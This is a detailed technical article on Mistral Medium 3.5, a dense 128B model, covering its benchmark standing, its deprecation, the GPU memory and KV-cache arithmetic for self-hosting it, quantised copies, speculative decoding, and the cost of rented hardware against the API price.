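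Medium 3.5 was fairly concise. On the much harder version 5.0.1 of the index, Artificial Analysis counted 55.2 million output tokens across all the tests, against a median of 63.8 million for comparable open models. NVIDIA had listed "more verbose outputs" among the model's drawbacks, but it was comparing the model with some closed ones. Medium 3.5 scored 5 on this version of the index, against a median of 4. Artificial Analysis gives Small 4 a score of 4, at a cost of $0.04 per task, whereas Medium 3.5 cost $1.04. Scores this low make it hard to tell models apart, so the one-point difference doesn't mean Small 4 had nearly caught up.

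Artificial Analysis later introduced a Progress Index, which separates models more clearly. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together. *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* lists Medium 3.5 at 257, just below Qwen3.5 122B A10B at 261. By then, newer sparse models of the same size were well ahead. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 284 with 12 billion active parameters, and InclusionAI's Ling-3.0-flash-VL scored 281 with 5.5 billion.

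Small models had improved even faster. In August, Willison had noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) that Alibaba's next dense 27-billion-parameter model was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, Qwen3.8 27B scored 303 on the Progress Index. Even K2 Horizon 7B, with about a twentieth of Medium 3.5's parameters, scored 263.

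Qwen3.8 27B gets its best score by reasoning for a very long time. At its highest setting, the average task took it 35.5 minutes, against 4.7 for Medium 3.5, so someone waiting at a screen might well prefer the Mistral model. Multiplying these times by each model's output speed gives roughly 109,000 tokens per task for the Qwen model and 40,000 for Medium 3.5. The Qwen model still does less arithmetic, at about 6 quadrillion operations per task against 10 quadrillion, because each of its tokens takes only about a fifth as many operations. With reasoning switched off, it used about 45,000 tokens per task and scored 262, level with Medium 3.5 at a similar length of output.

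Some people wanted a big dense model regardless of the scores. One user titled a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page "Finally dense 100b+!", and another started one to say they hadn't expected "a fat dense". A third user asked how 119 billion parameters could be Small, 128 billion Medium and 675 billion Large.

### Large 4 and the deprecation

Mistral returned to a sparse design with its next large model, Large 4, and opened a preview of it on 6 October 2026. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres.

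Mistral released Large 4's weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. Mistral reported that this raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding in a terminal, from 28% to 41%, one point ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. On Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, Large 4 nearly tied with GLM-5.3 while using 47% fewer tokens per task. Medium 3.5 had never been that close to the best open models.

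Two days later, Mistral deprecated Medium 3.5. Its documentation directs customers to Large 4 for new projects. Medium 3.5 had lasted six months, half as long as Medium 3.

The timing of Large 4's release is weak evidence that Mistral had tried the dense design and given up on it. Large 4 was newer, had eight times as many parameters and came out of a fresh training run on a large cluster, so it would probably have replaced Medium 3.5 whatever the older model's design. Mistral also hadn't abandoned sparse models before then. Large 3 and Small 4, both sparse, came out in the five months before Medium 3.5, which was the exception in that series.

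When Mistral announced Large 4, it said the model would be the foundation for a new generation of specialised and optimised models. Those models could inherit Large 4's sparse design, much as Medium 3.5 may have inherited its dense design from Devstral 2.

The change suited API customers, who don't have to fit the model in their own hardware's memory. It was less useful to people who had bought hardware for Medium 3.5, because four H100s have 320 GB of memory and a trillion parameters take up 500 GB even at 4 bits each. Small 4 would fit, but it had scored ten points lower on version 4.1 of the index. Those users could keep running Medium 3.5 or switch to Qwen3.6 27B, which scored higher and would fit on one of their GPUs.

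## Whether four GPUs are enough memory

Four H100s can hold Medium 3.5 as Mistral published it. The remaining memory fits either one conversation that fills the whole context window or about fifty conversations of 8,000 tokens. The results are very different on other GPUs.

### Where the claim comes from

Mistral had used the same number a year earlier. In its launch post for Medium 3, it offered deployment in "self-hosted environments of four GPUs and above" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Medium is the new large*). The Decoder repeated the figure, but nobody outside Mistral could check it because Medium 3's weights were closed.

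In December 2025, Mistral AI's launch post for Devstral 2, *Introducing* (2025), specified "a minimum of 4 H100-class GPUs". The Medium 3.5 announcement gave the same number but did not name the GPU. The Devstral 2 requirement is the best guide to what the company meant in April, since Medium 3.5 has the same text network with a vision encoder added.

### The weights

The weights take slightly more than 128 GB, the size at one byte per parameter, because Mistral left some parts in BF16. vLLM lists the vision encoder, the projector and the output matrix as BF16, and the file sizes add up only if the embedding table is too.

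| Part | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 layers | 121.8B | 1 | 121.8 GB |
| Embedding table and output matrix | 3.2B | 2 | 6.4 GB |
| Vision encoder and projector | 2.7B | 2 | 5.4 GB |
| **Total** | **127.7B** | | **133.6 GB** |

Mistral AI's Hugging Face repository contains three weight files of 50, 50 and 33.6 GB, which also add up to 133.6 GB.

The repository is 267 GB, about twice the size of the model's weights, because it holds two complete copies of them, one in Mistral's own file layout and one in Hugging Face's. A server loads only one copy, and SGLang uses the Hugging Face layout when both are present.

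### The KV cache

The rest of the memory goes mainly to the KV cache. With two bytes per number, each token takes:

2 × 88 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 360,448 bytes

The first 2 stands for the key and the value. The layer and head dimensions match Devstral 2's configuration file.

A conversation of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 3.6 GB, and one that fills the context window takes 94.5 GB, about 70% of the size of the weights. A full-size image takes up 3,025 positions, or 1.1 GB.

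Without grouped-query attention, a single full-length conversation would take 1,134 GB of memory. That is slightly more than the 1,128 GB on eight H200s, which are higher-memory versions of Nvidia's H100 and have 141 GB each.

### The budget for four H100s

Serving software leaves some of the 320 GB of memory in four H100s unused, because running out of GPU memory during a request can crash the server. According to the cloud provider Vultr, vLLM uses 90% by default and keeps the rest as a safety margin.

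1. 90% of 320 GB is 288 GB.
2. Subtracting 134 GB for the weights leaves 154 GB.
3. At 360,448 bytes per token, 154 GB holds about 427,000 tokens.
4. A full context window is 262,144 tokens, so the cache holds 1.6 full-length conversations.

In practice the cache holds somewhat fewer tokens, because the server also needs working memory for its calculations. The EAGLE draft model takes about 4 GB more per GPU, according to SGLang. On four GPUs that is 16 GB, which could otherwise hold 44,000 tokens of cache.

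An operator can also raise vLLM's memory limit from 90% to 95%, which adds 16 GB but makes crashes under heavy load more likely. If nobody needs to send images, leaving out the vision encoder and projector frees 5 GB, enough for another 15,000 tokens.

Two H100s would hold the weights but leave only 10 GB for the cache, enough for 28,000 tokens. Three would have enough memory for most work, but tensor parallelism, the usual way to split a model across GPUs, gives each GPU an equal share of every layer. Medium 3.5's eight key-value heads divide evenly among four GPUs but not among three, so four is the smallest practical number of H100s.

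### Other GPUs and number formats

The table repeats the calculation for other set-ups, again with 90% of the memory in use. The cache uses two bytes per number except where noted.

| Set-up | Usable memory | Weights | Tokens in cache | Full-length conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four H100s, FP8 weights** | 288 GB | 134 GB | 427,000 | 1.6 |
| Same, with an 8-bit cache | 288 GB | 134 GB | 854,000 | 3.3 |
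| Four H100s, BF16 weights | 288 GB | 255 GB | 90,000 | 0.3 |
| Four H100s, 4-bit weights | 288 GB | 75 GB | 591,000 | 2.3 |
| Two H200s, FP8 weights | 254 GB | 134 GB | 332,000 | 1.3 |
| Four H200s, FP8 weights | 508 GB | 134 GB | 1,036,000 | Just under 4 |

The cheapest improvement is to store the cache in 8 bits, which doubles the number of tokens it can hold without new hardware. According to Vultr, this slightly reduces the precision of the attention scores.

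BF16 weights still fit on four H100s, but they limit the longest conversation to about a third of the advertised context window. There is little reason to run the model this way on an H100, because Mistral published the layers in FP8 and converting them to a wider format doesn't restore the precision lost in rounding.

The conversion matters more for the A100, the H100's predecessor, which can't do FP8 arithmetic. NVIDIA lists the A100 as supported in its model catalogue but tested the model on H100s. Some software stores the weights in FP8 and expands each one to 16 bits only when it is needed, so four 80 GB A100s have the same memory budget as four H100s. Software that expands the whole model when loading it leaves room for only 90,000 tokens in the cache. NVIDIA also sold a 40 GB A100. Four of those have 160 GB in total, so the cache would hold only 28,000 tokens even with FP8 weights.

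### Four-bit copies and their quality

With 4-bit weights, four gaming GPUs are enough. RecViking's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B GGUF* offers compressed copies for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. It reports that the model ran on four 32 GB RTX 5090s with more than 150,000 tokens of context when the cache was also compressed to 4 bits.

RecViking lists the 4-, 5- and 6-bit files as 70, 83 and 96 GB, but these figures must be in GiB, because the 4-bit file averages 4.79 bits per weight and the text network's 125 billion parameters take up 75 GB at that rate. The estimate of 10 GB for a 200,000-token cache also looks too low, because a 4-bit cache of that length takes at least 18 GB by the formula above. The 4-bit weights and the larger cache still fit in the four cards' 128 GB.

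Unsloth's *Mistral 3.5*, a guide to running the model at home, recommends 64 GB of total memory for a 3-bit copy, 80 GB for 4 bits and 128 to 170 GB for 8 bits. These totals can include a computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower than a GPU's. The totals leave little room for long conversations, and the 128 GB minimum for 8 bits is less than the 134 GB that Mistral's own files need.

The best evidence on quality comes from NVIDIA (2026), which released a partly 4-bit copy in July and compared it with the FP8 original on seven tests, using the high reasoning setting for both.

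| Test | What it covers | FP8 | Partly 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Academic subjects | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| AA-LCR | Long documents | 62.1% | 65.1% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 42.5% | 42.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 88.9% | 88.8% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 70.3% | 69.2% |
| MMMU Pro | Questions with images | 63.4% | 62.8% |

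The two versions are practically equal. Coarser rounding is unlikely to have made the model better at reading long documents, so the three-point gain on AA-LCR is probably due to chance. The one-point loss on IFBench could easily be due to chance too.

NVIDIA reduced only the feed-forward blocks to 4 bits, in 83 of the 88 layers. Attention, the first four layers, the last layer and the KV cache stayed in FP8. About 70% of the parameters are therefore in 4-bit form, and the weights should take up around 95 GB. NVIDIA's sample command runs this compressed copy on four GPUs with a limit of 196,608 tokens, three-quarters of the full context window. The compressed copy requires Blackwell GPUs, so it can't run on H100s, which are a generation older.

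The smaller copies from other people compress more of the model, and less is known about their quality. The 4-bit copy described on Hugging Face compresses all 88 layers, including attention, and takes up 80 GB. Its maker tried it on essays, factual questions and lists of forbidden words but gives no benchmark scores. The maker also warns of a possible small loss in quality on requests that combine text and images, because calibration, which runs sample data through the model to decide how best to round its weights, used only text. RecViking's copies were calibrated only on short texts because runs with 32,000-token texts crashed.

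None of NVIDIA's seven tests involves a long task with tools, the main use Mistral promoted for Medium 3.5. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a small rise in the error rate per step could make it fail more tasks than one would expect from these scores. A company that wants to run coding agents on a 4-bit copy should first compare it with the FP8 version on its own work.

### Why the published instructions disagree

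Official instructions for Medium 3.5 range from two GPUs to sixteen.

| Source | Hardware | Total memory |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* | Four H100s | 320 GB |
| | Two or four H200s | 282 or 564 GB |
| | Two or four B200s | 384 or 768 GB |
| SGLang | Four H100s or H200s | 320 or 564 GB |
| | Two B200s or B300s | 384 GB or more |
| vLLM | Eight H200s (recommended) | 1,128 GB |
| | Four B200s | 768 GB |
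| | Two to eight MI300Xs | 384 to 1,536 GB |
| Mistral AI's model card | Eight GPUs, type not given | Unknown |
| NVIDIA's fine-tuning guide | One H200 node or two H100 nodes | 1,128 or 1,280 GB |

NVIDIA's support matrix for NIM, its ready-made packages for running models, is the clearest outside confirmation of Mistral's claim. It lists four 80 GB H100s with FP8 weights as a supported configuration, and it gives the same GPU counts for the sparse Small 4. SGLang also calls for four H100s or H200s, and its developers tested the model on four H200s. If memory is short, they suggest starting with a lower context limit, such as 32,768 tokens, and raising it once the server is stable.

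Mistral's sample commands use eight GPUs, but they are set up for a busy server. The vLLM command allows up to 128 requests at once and uses 80% of the GPU memory. If the GPUs are H100s, that leaves 378 GB for the cache, which holds about 1.05 million tokens. This is enough for four full-length conversations, or about 8,200 tokens for each of 128 requests. On four H100s with the same settings, each of the 128 requests would get only about 2,600 tokens. The sample commands are therefore consistent with the claim that four GPUs can run the model, but anyone who wants to use four has to change the command.

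vLLM's recommendation of eight H200s is also generous. It has enough room for eight full-length conversations even at 80% of the memory. The guide leaves out four H100s, and it advises users who run out of memory on H200s or MI300Xs to lower the context limit to 131,072 or 65,536 tokens.

The same guide says that one B200 or one MI300X can hold the weights. The MI300X is AMD's competitor to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and has 192 GB of memory. vLLM warns that the full context window doesn't fit on one MI300X, even without the vision encoder, and suggests a limit of 131,072 tokens. The arithmetic here agrees with this, as the text network takes 128 GB and a full-length conversation 94.5 GB, for a total of 223 GB. With half the context, the total is 175 GB. Short requests need much less memory. vLLM's developers ran 32 requests at once on one MI300X, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024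 of output, and together these need only 24 GB of cache.

The fine-tuning guide's figure of one H200 node or two H100 nodes is the hardest to reconcile with the others. At eight GPUs per node, two H100 nodes contain sixteen GPUs, compared with four in NVIDIA's support matrix. NVIDIA applies the guide's figure to both running and fine-tuning the model, but it makes sense only for fine-tuning.

The software in that guide converts the FP8 weights to BF16 as it loads them, which brings them to 255 GB. They would still fit on one H100 node, which has 640 GB. Training needs more memory because the computer also stores a gradient for each parameter (the direction in which to adjust it) and, with the most common training method, two running averages of past gradients. If each of these numbers takes two bytes, like the weights, every parameter needs eight bytes and the whole model needs about 1,020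 GB. That is too much for one H100 node but fits on one H200 node or two H100 nodes, which is the hardware NVIDIA names. NVIDIA doesn't give this calculation, so the match could be a coincidence, but running the model would not require that much memory.

### How many people can share four GPUs

The number of people a server can handle depends on how long their conversations are. This table shows how many conversations of a given length fit in the cache at once, with FP8 weights and 90% of the memory in use.

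| Tokens per conversation | Four H100s | Four H100s, 8-bit cache | Four H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 53 | 106 | 129 |
| 32,000 | 13 | 26 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 168,000 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 262,144 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The row for 168,000 tokens represents a long coding session with Vibe. With the settings Mistral AI suggests for self-hosted models, Vibe automatically shortens the conversation history at that length. Two developers with sessions that long would fill most of the cache on four H100s, and a third would have to wait.

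These limits apply to requests the server is processing at the same moment, so a much larger group can share the machine. If 500 employees can use a chat assistant and 5% are waiting for an answer at once, the server has to hold 25 conversations. At 8,000 tokens each, those fill less than half of the cache on four H100s. When the cache is full, new requests wait in a queue. Some software also moves part of the cache out of GPU memory, as Vultr describes for Nvidia's Dynamo.

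The cache also holds the tokens the model writes while it reasons, so it fills faster than the length of the questions would suggest. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the model used roughly 40,000 tokens per task. At that length, four H100s can hold about ten tasks at once if each is a single conversation.

Vultr points out that vLLM reserves the available memory in advance whatever the context limit is, so lowering the limit doesn't create more cache. But a lower limit stops one user with a very long document from taking space that dozens of others could use, so a company that mostly handles short questions has good reason to set one.

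Four H100s are enough for a chat assistant in a medium-sized organisation, for questions about documents of ordinary length, or for a few developers running coding agents. An 8-bit cache roughly doubles the load they can handle. A team that wants many agents working in parallel, or that regularly fills the context window, needs four H200s or eight H100s. One person who can accept a 4-bit copy of the model can run it on four RTX 5090s, and a user on Mistral AI's Hugging Face page reported running the model on two 96 GB RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell cards.

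## How fast it runs and what it costs to host

On four H100s, Medium 3.5 can generate at most about 100 tokens a second for a single user. Some desktop computers that can hold a 4-bit copy generate fewer than four tokens a second. Renting the H100s costs less than Mistral's launch API price only if the GPUs are in use for much of the day and night.

### The bandwidth limit

Because the GPUs have to read all of a dense model's weights for every token, memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second, puts a ceiling on the speed for one user:

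tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

An H100 reads up to 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), so four read up to 13.4 TB/s. Dividing that by 134 GB of weights gives a maximum of 100 tokens a second. A more precise maximum for text is about 107, because excluding the vision parts and the embedding table leaves 125 GB to read.

With one user, loading the weights limits speed more than arithmetic does. Four H100s can do nearly 8 quadrillion FP8 operations per second, enough for 32,000 tokens at 247 billion operations each, but the calculating units are idle almost all the time while the weights load.

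The table applies the formula to other machines, using the makers' bandwidth figures.

| Hardware | Bandwidth | Data read per token | Ceiling for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four H200s, FP8 | 19.2 TB/s | 125 GB | 154 tokens/s |
| **Four H100s, FP8** | 13.4 TB/s | 125 GB | 107 tokens/s |
| Two RTX Pro 6000s, 4-bit | 3.6 TB/s | 75 GB | 48 tokens/s |
| Two RTX Pro 6000s, FP8 | 3.6 TB/s | 125 GB | 29 tokens/s |
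| Apple M3 Ultra, 4-bit | 0.82 TB/s | 75 GB | 11 tokens/s |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, 4-bit | 0.27 TB/s | 75 GB | 3.6 tokens/s |
| AMD Strix Halo, 4-bit | 0.26 TB/s | 75 GB | 3.4 tokens/s |

The bandwidths of several GPUs add up only if the GPUs read at the same time, as they do with tensor parallelism. Some programs give each GPU its own group of layers instead. The GPUs then take turns, so four are no faster than one for a single user.

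Long conversations lower the maximum generation speed, because the model also reads the whole KV cache for each new token. On four H100s, 10,000 tokens of context make little difference, but 100,000 tokens reduce the maximum from 107 to 83 tokens a second, and a full context window reduces it to 61.

On Hacker News, parsimo2010 did the same calculation for a Strix Halo desktop, dividing 256 GB/s by a 70 GB file to get 3.65 tokens a second. Real machines fall a little short of their rated bandwidth. *Strix Halo (Ryzen AI Max+ 395) LLM Benchmark Results*, a post on the Level1Techs forum, reports a measured bandwidth of about 215 GB/s, which lowers the maximum for a 75 GB file to 2.9 tokens a second. Another Hacker News commenter mentioned reports of about 3 tokens a second, which is consistent with that figure.

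The forum post also shows how much faster a sparse model is on such a machine. Mistral Small 3.1, a dense model with 24 billion parameters, generated 13.6 tokens a second. Qwen 3 30B-A3B took up slightly more memory but generated 66.3 tokens a second, because it uses only 3 billion parameters per token. Reported speeds also support Salvatore Sanfilippo's claim that no dense model of 120 billion parameters could match his compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash. He reported 30 tokens a second on an M3 Ultra, nearly three times the most Medium 3.5 could reach on that machine.

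A person reads about six tokens a second, so 10 is fast enough for a short chat. Reasoning needs more speed because the user has to wait for thousands of tokens before the answer starts. Medium 3.5 used roughly 40,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. Generating that many would take 3.7 hours on a Strix Halo desktop at 3 tokens a second, and a little over six minutes on four H100s at their maximum speed. One Hacker News commenter, notatoad, was happy to leave jobs running overnight and thought a model 16 times slower would be just as useful for that. The Strix Halo desktop could finish two or three 40,000-token tasks in a night.

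### Measurements on one to eight GPUs

vLLM's developers ran their MI300X test on one, two, four and eight GPUs, sending 100 text requests, up to 32 at a time, with 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output each. The last column of the table is the shortest possible time per token given the bandwidth of 5.3 TB/s per GPU, counting both the weights and the KV cache of 32 conversations.

| GPUs | Output, all users | Wait for first token | Time per token | Speed per user | Minimum time per token |
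|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 438 tokens/s | 5.7 s | 55.2 ms | 18 tokens/s | 26.9 ms |
| 2 | 530 tokens/s | 5.3 s | 45.0 ms | 22 tokens/s | 13.5 ms |
| 4 | 729 tokens/s | 3.3 s | 33.0 ms | 30 tokens/s | 6.7 ms |
| 8 | 915 tokens/s | 2.5 s | 26.1 ms | 38 tokens/s | 3.4 ms |

With four GPUs, a user waited 3.3 seconds for the first token and another 34 seconds for the rest of a 1,024-token answer. The measured total of 729 tokens a second slightly understates steady-load throughput, because the test ran 100 requests, 32 at a time, and ended with about four requests on a nearly idle machine. At 32 requests every 37 seconds, the server would produce about 880 tokens a second.

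Splitting the model across GPUs didn't make its answers worse. It scored between 92.3% and 92.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with every number of GPUs tested.

Four GPUs produced only 1.7 times as much text as one. Reading the weights and cache became four times as fast, going by the minimum times in the table, but the rest of each step hardly changed, taking about 28 ms on one GPU and about 26 ms on four.

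Much of the remaining time on four GPUs probably goes to communication. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every block's output, and the GPUs have to exchange and add up their parts before the next block can start. With two blocks in each of 88 layers, they make 176 exchanges per step. vLLM's guide suggests running the small vision encoder separately on each GPU to avoid such exchanges there. The server also has to schedule requests, pick the next tokens and fit in new users' prompts.

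The test also kept the number of users at 32, so adding GPUs gave them little more work to share. Four MI300Xs, each running its own copy of the model, could serve 32 users each and write about 1,750 tokens a second in total. Each user would get 18 tokens a second instead of 30, and there would be less memory for long conversations. H100s can't run this setup because the FP8 weights don't fit on one.

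vLLM used AMD GPUs for its timings and SGLang used four H200s, so the speed of four H100s under load has to be estimated. Reading the weights and cache would take 4 ms longer per step than on four MI300Xs. If everything else took the same time, the H100s would produce about a tenth less text, or roughly 650 tokens a second in vLLM's test. But Nvidia's software may well be faster than AMD's, so 729 is a reasonable stand-in.

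Mistral's own service was faster for each user. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Medium 3.5 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives an average of 4.7 minutes per task, or about 140 tokens a second at 40,000 tokens per task. Four H100s can't reach that speed by generating one token per forward pass, so Mistral must have used faster hardware, more GPUs or speculative decoding.

Serving more users at once raises total output but slows the response to each user. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4* measured this on a large sparse model. Raising simultaneous requests from 4 to 128 increased each GPU's output from 907 to 5,145 tokens a second, while each user's speed fell from 108.5 to 18.6 tokens a second. The last step, from 32 requests to 128, raised total output by 68%. A similar gain would take Medium 3.5 from 729 to about 1,200 tokens a second on four GPUs.

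### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding gets around the bandwidth limit by producing several tokens for each reading of the large model's weights. Mistral's draft model, EAGLE, has only two layers and shares the large model's vocabulary and output matrix. With the recommended settings it works as follows:

1. The draft model writes three tokens, one after another.
2. Medium 3.5 processes all three in a single pass and computes its own probabilities at each position.
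3. The server goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and accepts or rejects each one. After a rejection, it discards the rest.
4. Medium 3.5 supplies the next token itself, either in place of the rejected one or after all three.

Each pass therefore yields between one and four tokens. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the standard method accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). For example, a token with q = 0.8 and p = 0.6 has a 75% chance of acceptance. After a rejection, the server samples a replacement from the tokens with p > q, in proportion to p − q. The text has exactly the same probabilities as if Medium 3.5 had generated every token itself, so the method doesn't reduce quality.

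If each drafted token has the same chance a of being accepted, the average number of tokens per pass is 1 + a + a² + a³. A chance of 80% would give almost three tokens. On four H200s with one user, SGLang's developers measured an average of 1.72, which corresponds to a chance of about 44% if their count includes the large model's own token. Output speed rose by a factor of 1.41, and the whole response took 29% less time. The speedup was smaller than 1.72 because drafting and checking made each step about 22% longer.

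*Performance report*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a bigger gain on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. The test used a 4-bit copy of the model with EAGLE in vLLM, one request at a time, with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

| Task | Output | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 256 tokens | 6.9 tokens/s |
| Code | 512 tokens | 8.9 tokens/s |
| JSON (structured data) | 701 tokens | 8.8 tokens/s |
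| Long code | 2,048 tokens | 9.1 tokens/s |

The same author had earlier got about 2 tokens a second without EAGLE, but that was in llama.cpp, so part of the difference may come from the software. Still, 9.1 tokens a second is well above the machine's ceiling of 3.6 for ordinary decoding, so EAGLE must have produced at least 2.5 tokens per pass on that task. Code and JSON were faster than free-form answers because their next tokens are easier to predict.

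Speculative decoding doesn't speed up prompt processing, because the model already processes many prompt tokens at a time. On the DGX Spark, a prompt of about 3,000 tokens took 16 seconds, or 190 tokens a second. At that rate, a 10,000-token document would take nearly a minute to process before the answer began. When the server started, loading the weights alone took over nine minutes.

*Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang*, another post on the forum, reports that Small 4 generates 26.8 tokens a second for one user, also with speculative decoding. That is about three times Medium 3.5's best speed on the same kind of machine, a much smaller gap than the twentyfold difference in active parameters.

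On Mistral AI's Hugging Face page, the user with two RTX Pro 6000 cards reported about 30 tokens a second. The ceiling on those cards is 29 for the FP8 weights and 48 for a 4-bit copy, so the user must have used a compressed copy, speculative decoding or both.

Dense models gain more from this technique than sparse ones. JarvisLabs, a GPU rental company, tested a related method in which the model drafts its own tokens. On a single RTX Pro 6000, the method made the dense Qwen3.6 27B 1.73 times as fast but the sparse Qwen3.6 35B-A3B only 1.17 times as fast. The sparse model was still almost three times as fast as the dense one, at 225 tokens a second against 79.

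EAGLE helps most when few people use the server. With many users, each pass already handles many tokens, and processing drafts that are then rejected takes capacity away from other requests. SGLang's developers suggest turning EAGLE off for large batches. An office with a shared server might therefore use it only when the server is quiet, such as on a slow afternoon.

### The configuration fault and other upkeep

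People who ran Medium 3.5 themselves in its first days could get worse answers than Mistral's own customers without knowing why, because the YaRN multiplier in the Transformers configuration was wrong. The multiplier helps set how strongly attention concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens, which YaRN adjusts according to how far it stretches the context. Short test questions might not have revealed the problem, because the damage was greatest in long sessions.

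Mistral corrected the file within days of the launch and pinned a notice dated 1 May to its Hugging Face page. The notice covered both fine-tuned and compressed models. RecViking built new compressed copies with the corrected value and removed two older ones. According to AI-Radar's *Inference Bug Resolved for Mistral Medium 3.5*, the developers who reissued the llama.cpp files also fixed an error in the separate files that handle images.

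SGLang gives priority to the Hugging Face version of the configuration, which contained the error. vLLM's sample command loads Mistral's own format instead, so self-hosters who followed it probably avoided the problem.

Self-hosting had smaller problems too. At launch, only development builds of vLLM supported the model. EAGLE needs an explicit number format in SGLang, or its settings conflict with the large model's. The maker of a 4-bit copy on Hugging Face had to add a missing image-settings file before recent vLLM builds would load it. On the DGX Spark, a faster loading method used so much memory that the server crashed. In its model card, Mistral AI recommends its API to anyone who gets poor results from a local server.

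Updating the software can also save money. In SemiAnalysis' test, a new version of SGLang produced 1.8 times as many tokens per GPU as the previous one on the same hardware when handling four requests at a time, and a third more when handling 32.

### Rented GPUs against the API price

H100 rental prices vary widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers of specialised cloud companies were paying $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Amazon charged $5.97 for capacity that customers book and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found prices from $1.38 to $12.29 in July.

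*Mistral Medium 3.5 (128B Dense, 256K)*, a guide from the GPU marketplace Clore.ai, lists four H100s at $24 to $48 a day. That is 25 to 50 cents per GPU-hour, which is far below the lowest price IntuitionLabs found and too unreliable to use for a budget.

At $2.74, four H100s cost $10.96 an hour, or about $8,000 a month. Suppose the requests are like those in vLLM's test, with equal amounts of input and output. A million tokens of each cost $9 through Mistral's API at launch prices, so the rent pays for itself at:

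10.96 ÷ 9 = 1.22 million output tokens per hour, or 338 per second

The table gives the break-even load at other rents and compares it with the 729 tokens a second that vLLM measured on four MI300Xs.

| Rent per GPU-hour | Four GPUs per hour | Break-even output | Share of 729 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (actual transactions) | $10.96 | 338 tokens/s | 46% |
| $3.53 (median advertised) | $14.12 | 436 tokens/s | 60% |
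| $5.97 (Amazon, prepaid) | $23.88 | 737 tokens/s | 101% |
| $12.29 (highest in July) | $49.16 | 1,517 tokens/s | 208% |

At the transaction price, the GPUs would have to run at nearly half of the tested load around the clock for self-hosting to match the API's cost. That load is about 28,500 requests a day, each with 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out. At Amazon's price, self-hosting would only just match the API even with 32 users active day and night.

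Idle time makes it hard for an ordinary company to break even. If people use the server only during a 40-hour working week, it stands idle for three-quarters of the time. To break even at $2.74, it would have to average about 1,420 tokens a second during working hours, which is more than the estimated 1,200 it produces with 128 users.

Suppose a company has 500 employees, and each sends 20 requests per working day, with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per request. The API would cost $2.97 per employee per month, or $1,485 in total, which is less than a fifth of the GPU rent. Self-hosting around the clock would break even at about 2,700 employees. If the company could rent the GPUs for only ten hours on each of 22 working days, the rent would fall to about $2,400 a month, and self-hosting would break even at 810 employees.

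Agent work reaches the break-even point with far fewer people than chat does. Artificial Analysis put the API cost of Medium 3.5 at $1.04 per task on its newest index, so $10.96 an hour buys 10 or 11 tasks. At 30 tokens a second, an agent would need about 22 minutes to write 40,000 tokens for one task, so four agents running nonstop could finish that many tasks in an hour. This estimate leaves out the time the server needs to read files and prompts, so the real number of agents needed is somewhat higher. A software team that keeps a queue of jobs running overnight has a better case for its own GPUs than a much larger office that uses the model only for chat.

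Agents also resend most of their conversation at every step, and the API charges much less for text it has already processed. Artificial Analysis calculates an average price of $1.16 per million tokens for 70% repeated input, 20% new input and 10% output, which implies about $0.15 per million for repeated input. A self-hosted server can make a similar saving only if it has enough memory to keep the KV cache between steps.

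For one person, hosting the model costs much more than using the API. Four H100s generating 107 tokens a second for a single user cost about $28 per million output tokens, compared with $7.50 through Mistral's API. Akamai's *Tarifs Cloud GPU* lists two RTX Pro 6000s at $6 an hour, which comes to $56 per million at 30 tokens a second. Qwen3.6 27B, which scored higher than Medium 3.5 on Artificial Analysis' index, would cost about $10 per million on one RTX Pro 6000 at the speed JarvisLabs measured.

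### Buying the GPUs, and costs the rent leaves out

Buying the hardware makes self-hosting more competitive. If a server with four H100s costs $150,000, lasts six years and uses 4 kilowatts at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, it works out to about $3.65 an hour, a third of the transaction rent. It would break even at 113 tokens a second around the clock, or 474 over a 40-hour week, which is within the load that vLLM tested. But the buyer pays up front and has to keep the server useful for six years, while Mistral replaced Medium 3.5 after six months.

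Owners are also protected from rising rents. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, about 65% for the RTX Pro 6000 and 160% for the H200. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributed an earlier 40% rise in H100 rents to demand for Anthropic's models, open models and newly funded AI companies. The break-even load rises by the same percentage as the rent.

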